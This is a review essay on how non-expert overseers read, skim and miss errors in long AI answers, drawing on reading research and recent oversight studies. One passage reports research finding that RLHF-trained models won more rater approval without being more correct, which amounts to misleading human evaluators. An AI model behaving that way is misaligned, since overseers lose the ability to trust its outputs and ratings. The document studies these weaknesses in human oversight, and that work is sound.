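# Lessons from reading and expertise research for supervising unfamiliar AI outputs

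## The task of checking an answer one could not have written

Oversight of AI output means deciding whether something an AI system has produced is good enough to accept, rate or act on. The person who decides is the *overseer*. Most current systems run on large language models, programs that learn to write text from huge collections of it. Some systems reply to questions in a chat window. Others, called *agents*, carry out a task over many steps and hand over the result. Both kinds may give the overseer several pages of clear, orderly prose or code on a subject she has never studied.

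A *non-expert overseer* lacks the domain knowledge needed to have produced the answer. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the answer, so a cardiologist who is an expert on one reply is a non-expert on the next if it concerns the taxation of a trust. The overseer would naturally start by reading the answer, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading an argument one could not have produced does not by itself settle whether to believe its conclusion.

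Psychologists studied parts of this task long before language models existed, measuring how people skim, which errors readers miss and how accurately readers judge their own understanding. Their results suggest where an overseer is likely to go wrong, though few of the people they studied were doing an overseer's job.

### Where the task arises

Companies that build language models hire people to rate answers, then train the models to give more answers like the better-rated ones. A mistaken rating therefore affects how the model later behaves. Large groups of non-specialists do well enough at simple jobs such as labelling images, but according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), they fail at judgments that require domain knowledge, such as whether health advice is clinically appropriate. AI laboratories now pay for some of this knowledge through platforms that supply doctors,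 lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

A specialist helps only to the extent that their speciality matches the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a paper on grading long research answers, compares near-experts with deep experts, whose expertise was closer to the question. Near-experts agreed with a language model grader about whether an answer was relevant 43.3% of the time, while deep experts agreed with it 54.7% of the time.

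Ratings can also improve while the answers do not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. Thirty-five hired readers judged answers to questions, and ten students judged computer programs, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved the trained model's work more often, although it was correct no more often, and they approved a larger share of the wrong answers.

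People who use AI agents have to oversee them, whether or not they want to. Agents pause to ask permission for their next action, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention. The finished output is often long text or code with no single correct version to compare it with. Even people at AI labs read less of it than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

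Selsam and his colleagues could presumably follow the code if they had time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too hard for experts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats speed and unfamiliar subject matter as separate reasons why supervision fails to keep up. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to oversee it, so an engineer who stops reading code for lack of time may eventually lose the expertise to oversee it.

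People who act on AI advice in daily life, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot to interpret her lease, have the least support. Chatbot providers tell them to check important replies, but Mitchell and colleagues find almost no tools that would help them do so. Laws and design research tend to focus on people who are better prepared. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the typical overseer is a domain expert or someone with training in how AI fails.

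*Scalable oversight* is the field that develops methods for weaker judges to supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In training, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the aim is to get a reliable reward signal from supervisors who are scarce or less capable than the system. Some methods break a hard question into easier ones. In another, debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. When the judge is a person, all of these methods still rely on that person's judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this assumes one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. It remains an open question whether the pieces are easier to judge than the whole in the hard-to-supervise AI safety research that the paper considers. For now, the ordinary safeguard is a person reading the answer, and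 Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory uses scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Understanding, feeling and knowing

An overseer who finishes a long answer and thinks "that makes sense" may understand it or only feel that she does. She may also not know whether it is true. Feeling that she understands the answer, understanding it, and knowing whether it is true are separate, and none guarantees the others.

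A reader can fully understand a clear account of a drug interaction that does not exist. She can also gain evidence for a claim without understanding where it came from. Zhang and colleagues imagine a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. She picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule contains a conflict, that check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, and further checks add evidence, though she learns nothing about how the schedule was made. *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* (Wolfe and Bowdle, 2024) reports that students tend to judge their own understanding inaccurately.

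Readers understand a text at more than one level. The *textbase* is a reader's mental record of the text's explicit content: its individual ideas, the links between them and the topics they fall under. The *situation model* is a mental model of the situation the text describes, which the reader builds from the text and prior knowledge. The psychologist Walter Kintsch developed the distinction with colleagues in the 1980s, and his construction-integration model describes how readers build both.

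Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, show how a reader can remember a text without understanding it. Their example is two sentences from an instructional text about the heart, paraphrased here: blood can pass from the atria down into the ventricles through openings in the walls between them, and the openings are called valves because they open only one way, like trapdoors. A reader who has never heard of atria can repeat this by rote and report that it was about valves. But without a picture of the heart as two halves, each with an upper chamber, a lower chamber and a valve between them, the reader cannot make correct inferences about how the heart works. For example, if a valve fails to shut when the ventricle below it squeezes, blood leaks back up. The passage doesn't state this, so the reader would have to infer it.

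If the passage wrongly said that the valves open when the ventricles squeeze, it would be just as easy to memorise. A reader with only a textbase would have nothing to check the claim against, but a reader with a working model of the heart would realise that blood would then flow the wrong way.

In *Discourse updating*, Richter and Singer describe evidence that readers build such models. People read a story in which a bear was older than a hawk and the hawk was older than a wolf. Afterwards, they were faster and more accurate at confirming that the bear was older than the wolf, which they had not read, than at confirming the two sentences they had. If they had only stored a copy of the sentences, the result would have been the opposite. A mental line-up of the animals by age, with the bear and the wolf at its ends, explains it.

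A missing situation model can be hard to notice from outside. Long, Johns and Jonathan (2011), in *A memory-retrieval view of discourse representation*, review experiments in which people who did or did not know Star Trek read Star Trek stories and control stories, then judged whether test sentences had appeared in them. Overall, both groups recognised the sentences equally well. For the Star Trek stories only, the knowledgeable readers more often recollected details of having read a sentence. Prior knowledge has large effects when people must recall a text unprompted, but few studies have found any effect when they need only recognise its ideas. Extrapolating to AI answers, an overseer who recognises every point in a reply has shown that she read it, but not that she would catch a false point.

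Even a rich situation model can describe something false. Readers assess truth through *validation*, checking each new statement against earlier text and what they already know. A non-expert can tell whether an answer's paragraphs are consistent with each other, but to judge whether they are true, she needs knowledge she does not have or something outside the answer to check them against.

### Sensitivity, bias and the deference baseline

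Suppose an AI system gives 200 answers, of which 150 are right. Overseer A accepts 135 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones. Overseer B accepts 120 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 150) | 135 | 120 | 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected | 15 | 30 | 0 |
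| Correct judgements (of 200) | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |

Both overseers judge 75% of the answers correctly, the same accuracy they would reach by accepting all 200 unread. The accuracy an overseer would get by accepting every answer is the *deference baseline*, and neither A nor B beats it. But B catches twice as many errors as A. *Over-reliance*, accepting a wrong AI answer, happens 35 times with A and 20 times with B.

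Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, brings out the difference. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from AI. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

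where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well a judge tells correct from incorrect answers, whatever her general leaning. *Response bias*, c, measures the leaning: a negative value means that she tends to accept, a positive one that she tends to reject.

For A, H is 135/150 = 0.90 and F is 35/50 = 0.70, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and c = −0.90. For B, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, so d′ is about 1.09 and c about −0.29. B tells right answers from wrong ones better than A does and is less inclined to accept an answer. If B kept the same sensitivity but accepted 90% of the right answers, as A does, she would also accept about 29 of the 50 wrong ones and score 78%.

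The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a hit is a caught error, which reverses the sign of c but does not change d′. The paper also covers the case where an overseer catches every error or none, which makes z infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the count and one to the total before dividing.

Compared with accepting every answer, an overseer gains a point for each wrong answer she rejects and loses one for each right answer she rejects, so she beats that baseline only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. A's 30 rejections and B's 60 both split evenly between right and wrong answers, which is why both overseers tie with the baseline at 75%. Better AI makes the baseline harder to beat. If 190 of the 200 answers were right and B rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before,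 she would reject 38 right answers to catch 6 wrong ones and score 79%, against a baseline of 95%.

This bookkeeping counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. Whenever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, B does better than A, and A does better than accepting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes the general point that how lenient to be depends on the stakes.

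Actual overseers often have poor sensitivity, and their bias is not always towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews, where the AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted their judgement, and in 20% of cases where it wrongly contradicted a correct one. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which is a bias towards rejection. In the hotel-review data the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so accepting its answers more readily would have raised people's accuracy but made them less useful as a check.

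Those people could form their own opinion on each case, and they mostly stuck to it. Someone who could not have written the answer has a weaker opinion of it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people without domain expertise reached 71% accuracy after questioning a model that scored 75% on its own.

Knowledge should matter most for sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and considers whether overseers can detect the relevant cues at all. A warning to be careful supplies no new cues, so it should shift the criterion (c), or how readily an overseer rejects an answer, and leave d′ roughly unchanged. A count of errors caught cannot distinguish the two effects, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error.

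### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about overseers varies in relevance, so each claim below includes a grade. In a *test with AI answers*, people judged output that an AI system had produced, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A *test with other texts* used stories, textbook passages or articles, as in the Star Trek studies. An *extrapolation* applies a result from other texts to AI oversight before anyone has tested it there. Some evidence falls between these grades. For example, the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed contain real AI output, but each output was a label or a probability for a single case, so applying the results to six pages of prose is partly extrapolation. The grades describe only relevance, so a careful old experiment on textbook passages may deserve more trust than a small new one on chatbots.

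Most classic studies of reading measured students' memory or learning, not professional judgements of whether a text is true. Wolfe and Bowdle, who write for college teachers, judge study methods by their link with exam marks. Highlighting and looking over notes went with lower marks, while practice exams and explaining a problem went with higher ones. A student can usually assume the textbook is right, but an overseer has to decide whether the AI's answer is. She may do better than the students did, since she can expect errors and look things up. She may also do worse, because an AI, unlike a textbook, may have been trained on ratings from readers like her, which can favour answers that only seem right.

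## How people skim a long text

Skimming is fast, selective reading in which the reader skips words, paragraphs or whole pages. People skim when they want a general grasp of a text but don't have time to read all of it. Searching is different because the reader knows what she wants, such as a dose or a date, and can stop when she finds it. In *A Comparison of the Eye Movement Patterns*, Lindsey (2019) could tell scanning for particular information from reading for full comprehension by how the eyes moved. An overseer can search an answer for problems she has thought of in advance, but she usually doesn't know what the error looks like or where it is.

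Speed reading is meant to let people read faster with no loss of comprehension. Evelyn Wood introduced a well-known training programme for it in 1959. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Readers are unlikely to go from about 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 and still understand a text as well. If moderate comprehension is enough, they can finish it faster by skimming.

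At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word AI answer takes twelve minutes to read. An overseer who approves it after four minutes has either skipped much of it or understood it less well. Rayner and colleagues conclude that reading speed depends mainly on language skill, including vocabulary, so an overseer outside her field may need longer.

### The satisficing account

A skimmer has to decide what to skip before she knows what it contains. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, propose that she does this by *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. She starts each paragraph at the beginning and keeps a rough sense of how quickly she is gaining useful information. When the rate falls below some minimum, she jumps to the next paragraph. She sets a higher minimum when she has less time for the amount of text, so under heavy time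 pressure she begins every paragraph but finishes few.

Favouring beginnings makes sense if writers put important points first and later sentences partly repeat them. Duggan and Payne acknowledge that the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain how readers measure their gain or choose the minimum, and readers may be judging the paragraph, the page and the whole document at the same time.

The main alternative to satisficing is *sampling*, in which a reader first glances at all the texts, compares them and then chooses what to study. In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) gave people limited time with several texts about the human heart, ranging from a children's book to a medical textbook. Most people satisficed. They spent longest on each text when they first opened it and did not explicitly compare the texts. They favoured easier texts when they had less time, and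 shifted towards harder ones when they expected a harder test. In an earlier experiment by Reader and Payne, however, most readers sampled when they had brief summaries of the texts.

### What skimmers take in

In experiments reviewed by Duggan and Payne, Masson (1982) found little sign that skimmers pick out the important parts of a text. People read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, then judged whether statements matched what they had read. Each statement concerned an important point, concerned a minor detail, or required an inference. Faster reading reduced sensitivity (d′) by roughly the same amount for all three types. It also slowed responses to statements about details but not to those about important points, which led Masson to suggest that skimmers think harder about important material even though they do not look at it selectively.

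Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts gave skimmers little choice of what to read. They used two magazine articles of 3,134 and 3,252 words, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, each divided into 11 pages with headings. Thirty-two students had a little over five minutes per article, so reading all of it would have required 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article freely and was shown only the first or second half of the other, to read at a normal pace. Afterwards the students judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false, and half were false.

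| Statements | How the student read | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important points | Skimmed the whole | 83% | 28% | 1.67 | −0.18 |
| | Read half | 67% | 29% | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Minor details | Skimmed the whole | 70% | 40% | 0.92 | −0.14 |
| | Read half | 61% | 32% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Inferences | Skimmed the whole | 77% | 31% | 1.38 | −0.12 |
| | Read half | 68% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.08 |

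Skimming helped with important points, but the small differences in d′ for details and inferences were not statistically reliable. Students were also more inclined to answer "true" after skimming, as the negative values of c show. Duggan and Payne analysed this as a general bias across true and false statements. It did not lead students to accept more false statements about important points, but they accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details after skimming, compared with 32% after reading half the text.

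Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they have understood more than their incomplete situation model supports. Another explanation is possible, because the experiment compared skimmers with students who had read half the article, not with people who had read all of it. Those students were judging many statements about pages they had never seen, which could have made them reluctant to answer "true".

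A second experiment compared skimming with reading half of every paragraph. Another 32 students skimmed one article, and in the other saw only the first or only the second half of each paragraph, with rows of Xs in place of the rest. For important points, d′ was 1.42 after skimming, 1.27 after reading the first halves and 1.21 after reading the second halves. Neither these differences nor those in the bias towards "true" were reliable. Much of skimming's benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from spreading attention over the whole article, which takes no skill at finding the important sentences.

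An eye-tracker recorded where the skimmers looked, with usable data from 28 of them. They spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of the page and on earlier pages. The students who saw only first halves did not reliably outscore those who saw only second halves, although Duggan and Payne had expected them to. Readers seem to favour beginnings even where beginnings are not much more informative.

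Duggan and Payne (2011) later analysed the same eye movements in more detail in *Skim reading by satisficing*. They concluded that readers could direct their attention to the most important information and that this helped them remember the text. Even so, the skimmers' selection in this experiment did not reliably beat reading an arbitrary half of each paragraph.

Two further experiments arranged the articles like websites. When students could move only up and down a menu, skimming gave no advantage. When they could also move directly between pages on the same topic, the advantage for important points returned. The bias towards "true" appeared with the restrictive menu but not with the freer one. It was reliable in two of the four experiments.

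*Readers text skimming behavior changes with variation in working memory capacity* reports that skimmers spent more time on earlier text, but those with more working memory (the capacity to hold and manage information in mind) spread their time more evenly.

### Which errors a skimmer would miss

In all these experiments, readers saw the false statements in a test after reading. An overseer encounters false statements in the text itself, so any prediction from these results about which ones she will miss is an extrapolation.

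Skimmers will probably miss errors in details more often than errors in main points, because they were worst at telling true details from false ones. If an answer recommends the wrong treatment, a supervisor who skims it has a fair chance of at least noticing the recommendation, but if it recommends the right treatment at the wrong interval, she may never read the interval. Skimmers will probably also miss errors more often when they come late in a paragraph, page or document, since skimmers spend less time there.

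Readers can notice a third kind of error only by connecting two statements. An answer might mention on its first page that a patient has kidney disease, then on its fourth recommend a drug that is unsafe for such patients. *The Impact of Reading at Rapid Rates on Inference Generation* suggests that fast readers often fail to make such connections. After reading a passage, people had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. Typical readers responded faster to words related to an inference from the passage than to neutral words, which suggests they had drawn the inference. The study found no such difference for trained skimmers and speed readers, but that doesn't prove they drew no inferences.

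The prediction that overseers are more accepting when they hurry has the weakest support. It rests on a bias that appeared in two of four experiments, and only in comparison with people who had read half a text.

A more basic problem with satisficing as a way of checking is that the reader also tracks how much she feels she is learning, and a false sentence can feel as informative as a true one. She leaves a paragraph that repeats familiar points because it feels unrewarding, even if it contains a mistake. If overseers under time pressure favour easier material, as Wilkinson and colleagues' readers did, they will spend the least time on the technical passages that a non-expert may most need to check.

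If errors are spread evenly through an answer, an overseer who reads half the sentences and recognises half the errors in them will catch a quarter of all the errors. Reading every sentence would raise that to half. To catch more, she would need more knowledge or an outside check.

### How people read AI answers

Researchers have begun to record how people read AI answers, and they have found the same preference for beginnings. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) hired online workers to question chatbots about topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. The workers rated the answers while their webcams tracked their gaze. On average, they gave more attention to the early part of an answer. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time on the early part of longer ones. Some workers read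 steadily to the end, while others barely read the answer.

That study probably makes raters look more diligent than they are. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, and the researchers excluded 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much text they had viewed and how well they summarised the conversation. The study measured where people look in AI answers, but it didn't test whether they miss errors in the parts they neglect.

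In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, most of them professionals used to analytical work, to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning problems. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers, which gave a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. People correctly rejected an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. If skimming were the main cause of the misses, people should have done best on the short answers, but they did worst on them. However, even the longest answers had only 150 words, so nobody needed to skim. With only seven wrong answers across three length groups, a few unusually hard problems could also have produced the pattern.

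Few readers open the sources behind an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that task, the students hovered over or clicked on references at rates below 25% for every system, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had not told the students to use the references.

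Ordinary web searchers may have no such aim. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on some results pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Many of them may have wanted only a quick fact.

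Researchers who use AI to review scientific literature read in a way that resembles sampling more than satisficing. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from a tool that writes reports in collapsible sections, each with a one-sentence summary. Reading in order was still the most common pattern, but users skipped the introduction 43% of the time, and in 52.4% of reports they opened non-adjacent sections. The summaries may encourage this sampling, as they did in Reader and Payne's experiment. The drawback for an overseer is that she uses summaries written by the system she is checking to decide what to check.

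Users clicked to see the evidence for a claim 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first. The logs can't show whether they found any errors that way.

Software developers have gone furthest in replacing reading with quicker checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their work. Most did not deliberately follow an agent's reasoning while it ran. When it had finished, several judged the result by the agent's plan, assuming the code would follow it. "I just look at the plan," one said. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed function names and the agent's own summary of its changes.

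A plan is shorter than the code and easier to judge, but it records only what the agent intended to do. An overseer who reads only the plan can catch a bad approach but will miss any place where the code departs from the plan. Tests examine the code itself, but only for behaviour that someone thought to test. One developer said he could ignore the code entirely if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the software should do, but few real projects could guarantee that.

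The developers also tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He thought the lines "looked legit", and he had reviewed every one, so reading more would not have helped him. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, and the interviews describe habits but don't measure how many errors the developers missed.

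### When skimming is a sensible choice

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow, not as laziness. They use "satisficing" broadly, to mean good-enough supervision. Mitchell and colleagues agree that shortcuts are practical and important, but worry that relying on them will leave people with poor control over increasingly capable agents.

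Duggan and Payne's first experiment partly supports the defence of skimming. Someone with five minutes for a twelve-minute text will learn more of its main ideas by skimming all of it than by reading the first half carefully and stopping. Skimming is therefore a good choice when she needs the main ideas, or when a mistake in the details would do little harm. Some of the developers made this distinction. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations, while another approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked.

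Skimming is also better suited to rejecting an answer than to accepting one. An overseer who sees that an answer addresses the wrong question, or rests on a premise she knows to be false, can send it back without reading the rest. But she learns little about the parts she skipped if she finds nothing wrong in the parts she read. She can still use the skim to decide where to read closely, provided she chooses passages by how much damage an error there would do, not by how interesting they are.

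## Why readers miss errors and contradictions

An overseer who reads every sentence will still miss errors. In the experiments below, people with no time limit overlooked contradictions between neighbouring sentences and accepted statements they knew enough to reject. Many did so even after being warned that the material contained mistakes. This is partly because of how people normally understand what they read.

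### How checking fits into comprehension

Kintsch's *construction-integration model* divides comprehension into two phases, which Richter and Singer illustrate with the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce." In the construction phase, the reader takes in the sentence's ideas, which bring others to mind with little selection: that the turtle was feeding, how this connects with earlier sentences, that turtles eat plants, and that turtles walk slowly. In the integration phase, the ideas most connected to the rest become more active, while poorly connected ones, such as the turtle's speed, fade. The reader keeps a few of the most active ideas in working memory and repeats both phases with the next piece of text.

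The original two phases explain how a reader reaches a coherent interpretation, but not how she checks whether it is true. Newer versions of the model therefore add validation, a check that a new idea must pass before the reader adds it to her situation model.

*Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) explains its results with O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model, which describes when readers check new text against what they remember. The text first calls up related memories (resonance), then the reader links them with the text (integration) and checks whether the two fit (validation). The three processes overlap and need no deliberate effort. Once the fit is good enough, the reader moves on, although some checking may continue during the next sentence.

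On this account, readers can miss an error because the information that conflicts with it never comes to mind, or because the error fits well enough for them to keep reading.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose an AI answer about the heart contains three mistakes:

| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The heart has four chambers on page one and three on page four | Another sentence in the answer |
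| Known falsehood | The heart pumps air around the body | Knowledge the reader has |
| Unfamiliar falsehood | The mitral valve is on the right side of the heart (it is on the left) | Knowledge the reader lacks |

An overseer can catch contradictions and known falsehoods from the page alone, but not unfamiliar falsehoods. Whether a falsehood is unfamiliar depends on the reader. A cardiologist, for example, would recognise the mistake about the mitral valve at once. For a non-expert, many of the factual errors in a specialist answer will be unfamiliar falsehoods, which she cannot catch by reading more closely.

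Readers can miss a contradiction because they fail to store one of the conflicting statements in memory, or because they store both but never compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* examined which of these explains children's failures. An overseer who misses a contradiction between pages one and four of an AI's output may have forgotten page one by the time she reads page four. If she can repeat both statements when asked, she failed to compare them.

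### Contradictions on the page

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each and told them to look for contradictions. An experimenter first pointed out two examples in a practice text. Half the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. In two of each student's three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The students rated their understanding from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

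The wording of the last sentence also varied. According to the next-to-last sentence of a text on politics, voters' preferences fluctuate frequently. One version of the last sentence explained "this stability" in opinion as if the text had already mentioned it, which linguists call *given* information. In the other version, confusion discourages people from taking part in politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as *new* information.

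| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Missed it | Missed it and claimed good understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to how readers connect sentences. When readers see "This stability", they look back for what it refers to and find fluctuations instead. But they don't expect new information to match anything earlier, so they attach it to the nearest suitable idea, here the confused citizens, without comparing it with the polls. Introductory paragraphs make the problem worse by giving readers more ideas to attach it to.

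Reluctance to report problems doesn't explain why readers missed more contradictions in the longer texts. When a text had no contradiction, readers wrongly reported one in the last two sentences 19% of the time for the longer texts and 15% for the shorter ones. If these reports count as false alarms and caught contradictions count as hits, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.8 for one paragraph to 0.9 for three. The misses were also spread across students about as evenly as would be expected by chance, so a few careless students don't account for them.

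Students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had caught a contradiction. They rated their understanding 3 or 4 after 68% of the contradictions they missed and 80% of those they caught. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a failed match. A smoothly worded contradiction may not alert them in this way.

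In two earlier pilot studies with a 1,600-word text on visual perception, 92% and 95% of readers claimed to understand a passage that contradicted what came before. These figures are less alarming than they look because the experimenters hadn't warned readers about contradictions, and the passage conflicted with a conclusion that readers had to work out for themselves. In the second pilot, only 63% and 47% of readers claimed to understand the two earlier passages they rated, so many readers may not have had that conclusion in mind.

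Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, found that many people who missed a contradiction recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, and others had explained the conflict away. They reproduced these results in the construction-integration model by exaggerating the extra weight that readers normally give to important statements. A reader who commits too strongly to her overall interpretation, or to her prior beliefs, suppresses the statement that doesn't fit.

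Applying this to AI answers is an extrapolation, but a worrying one. An answer that opens with a clear conclusion gives the overseer an interpretation before she has seen any support for it. If a later paragraph undermines the conclusion, she may forget that paragraph or find a way to reconcile the two.

### Errors that readers know enough to catch

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, with participants who knew that some of the questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that these participants answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge. Nobody made the mistake when the question named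 Nixon instead of Moses.

The usual explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept the sentence if enough of that part fits. Readers can miss the error when Moses is substituted for Noah because both are old men from the Bible with leading roles in famous stories. Nixon has too little in common with Noah to be accepted in the same way.

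People might also notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Their 98 students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if they contained no mistake. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Politeness and lack of effort therefore can't explain much of the illusion, though expertise in the subject does reduce it.

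More time helps readers catch errors, but only somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 people answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answer again with no time limit. They got 20% of the faulty questions right at first and 36% on the second attempt, compared with 92% of the normal questions. Even on the rushed first attempt, people were less confident when they fell for a faulty question than when they answered a normal one, so some part of the mismatch had apparently registered.

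Readers are also more likely to miss a false statement when it is in an aside. In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) had students underline false statements in short paragraphs, which they could reread as often as they liked. Students caught 80% of the false statements in the main part of a sentence, but only 69% of those in an aside, such as "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing". These figures leave out facts that the student turned out not to know. Students later recognised the false statements in asides about as well as the others, so they had read them but had not questioned them.

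In an earlier experiment by Baker, a passage about how governors win over legislators mentioned in passing that Ronald Reagan had been governor of Montana. Most of the students knew he had governed California, but only 24% noticed the error when asked to underline anything hard to understand. A warning that some facts would be wrong raised this to 51%.

Baker and Wagner's finding seems to conflict with that of Glenberg and colleagues, whose readers were better at catching contradictions in information presented as already established. Baker and Wagner reconcile the two by noting that the readers had different tasks. A phrase such as "this stability" makes readers search the earlier text, which contains the contradiction. To catch a statement that contradicts what they already know, readers have to search their own knowledge, and they are less likely to do that when the writer presents the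 statement as background.

If the same holds for AI answers, an overseer should be wary of asides. If she knows that aspirin thins the blood, she would probably object to "Aspirin thickens the blood", but she might miss the same error in "Aspirin, which thickens the blood, is cheap and widely available", because that sentence seems to be about price. A language model could also make Moses-type errors, such as naming the wrong drug from the right family. She would miss these plausible substitutes if she only partly matched the answer against what she knows.

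### Do readers check everything they read?

Researchers disagree about how well validation works. Singer (2013), in *Validation in Reading Comprehension*, argues that it starts immediately and needs no special intention. Richter and O'Brien have reached similar conclusions. Much of their evidence comes from reading times. Readers slow down when a story describes Mary as a vegetarian and later has her order a cheeseburger. They also slow down when they read that an instructor "came in" to a health club although the story had left the main character waiting outside. In other experiments, a statement's plausibility affected people's responses even when they only had to judge the colour of a word.

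Other researchers stress how often the checking fails. People miss the contradictions and false facts described above. They also pick up obvious falsehoods from stories, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and repeat them on later general knowledge tests.

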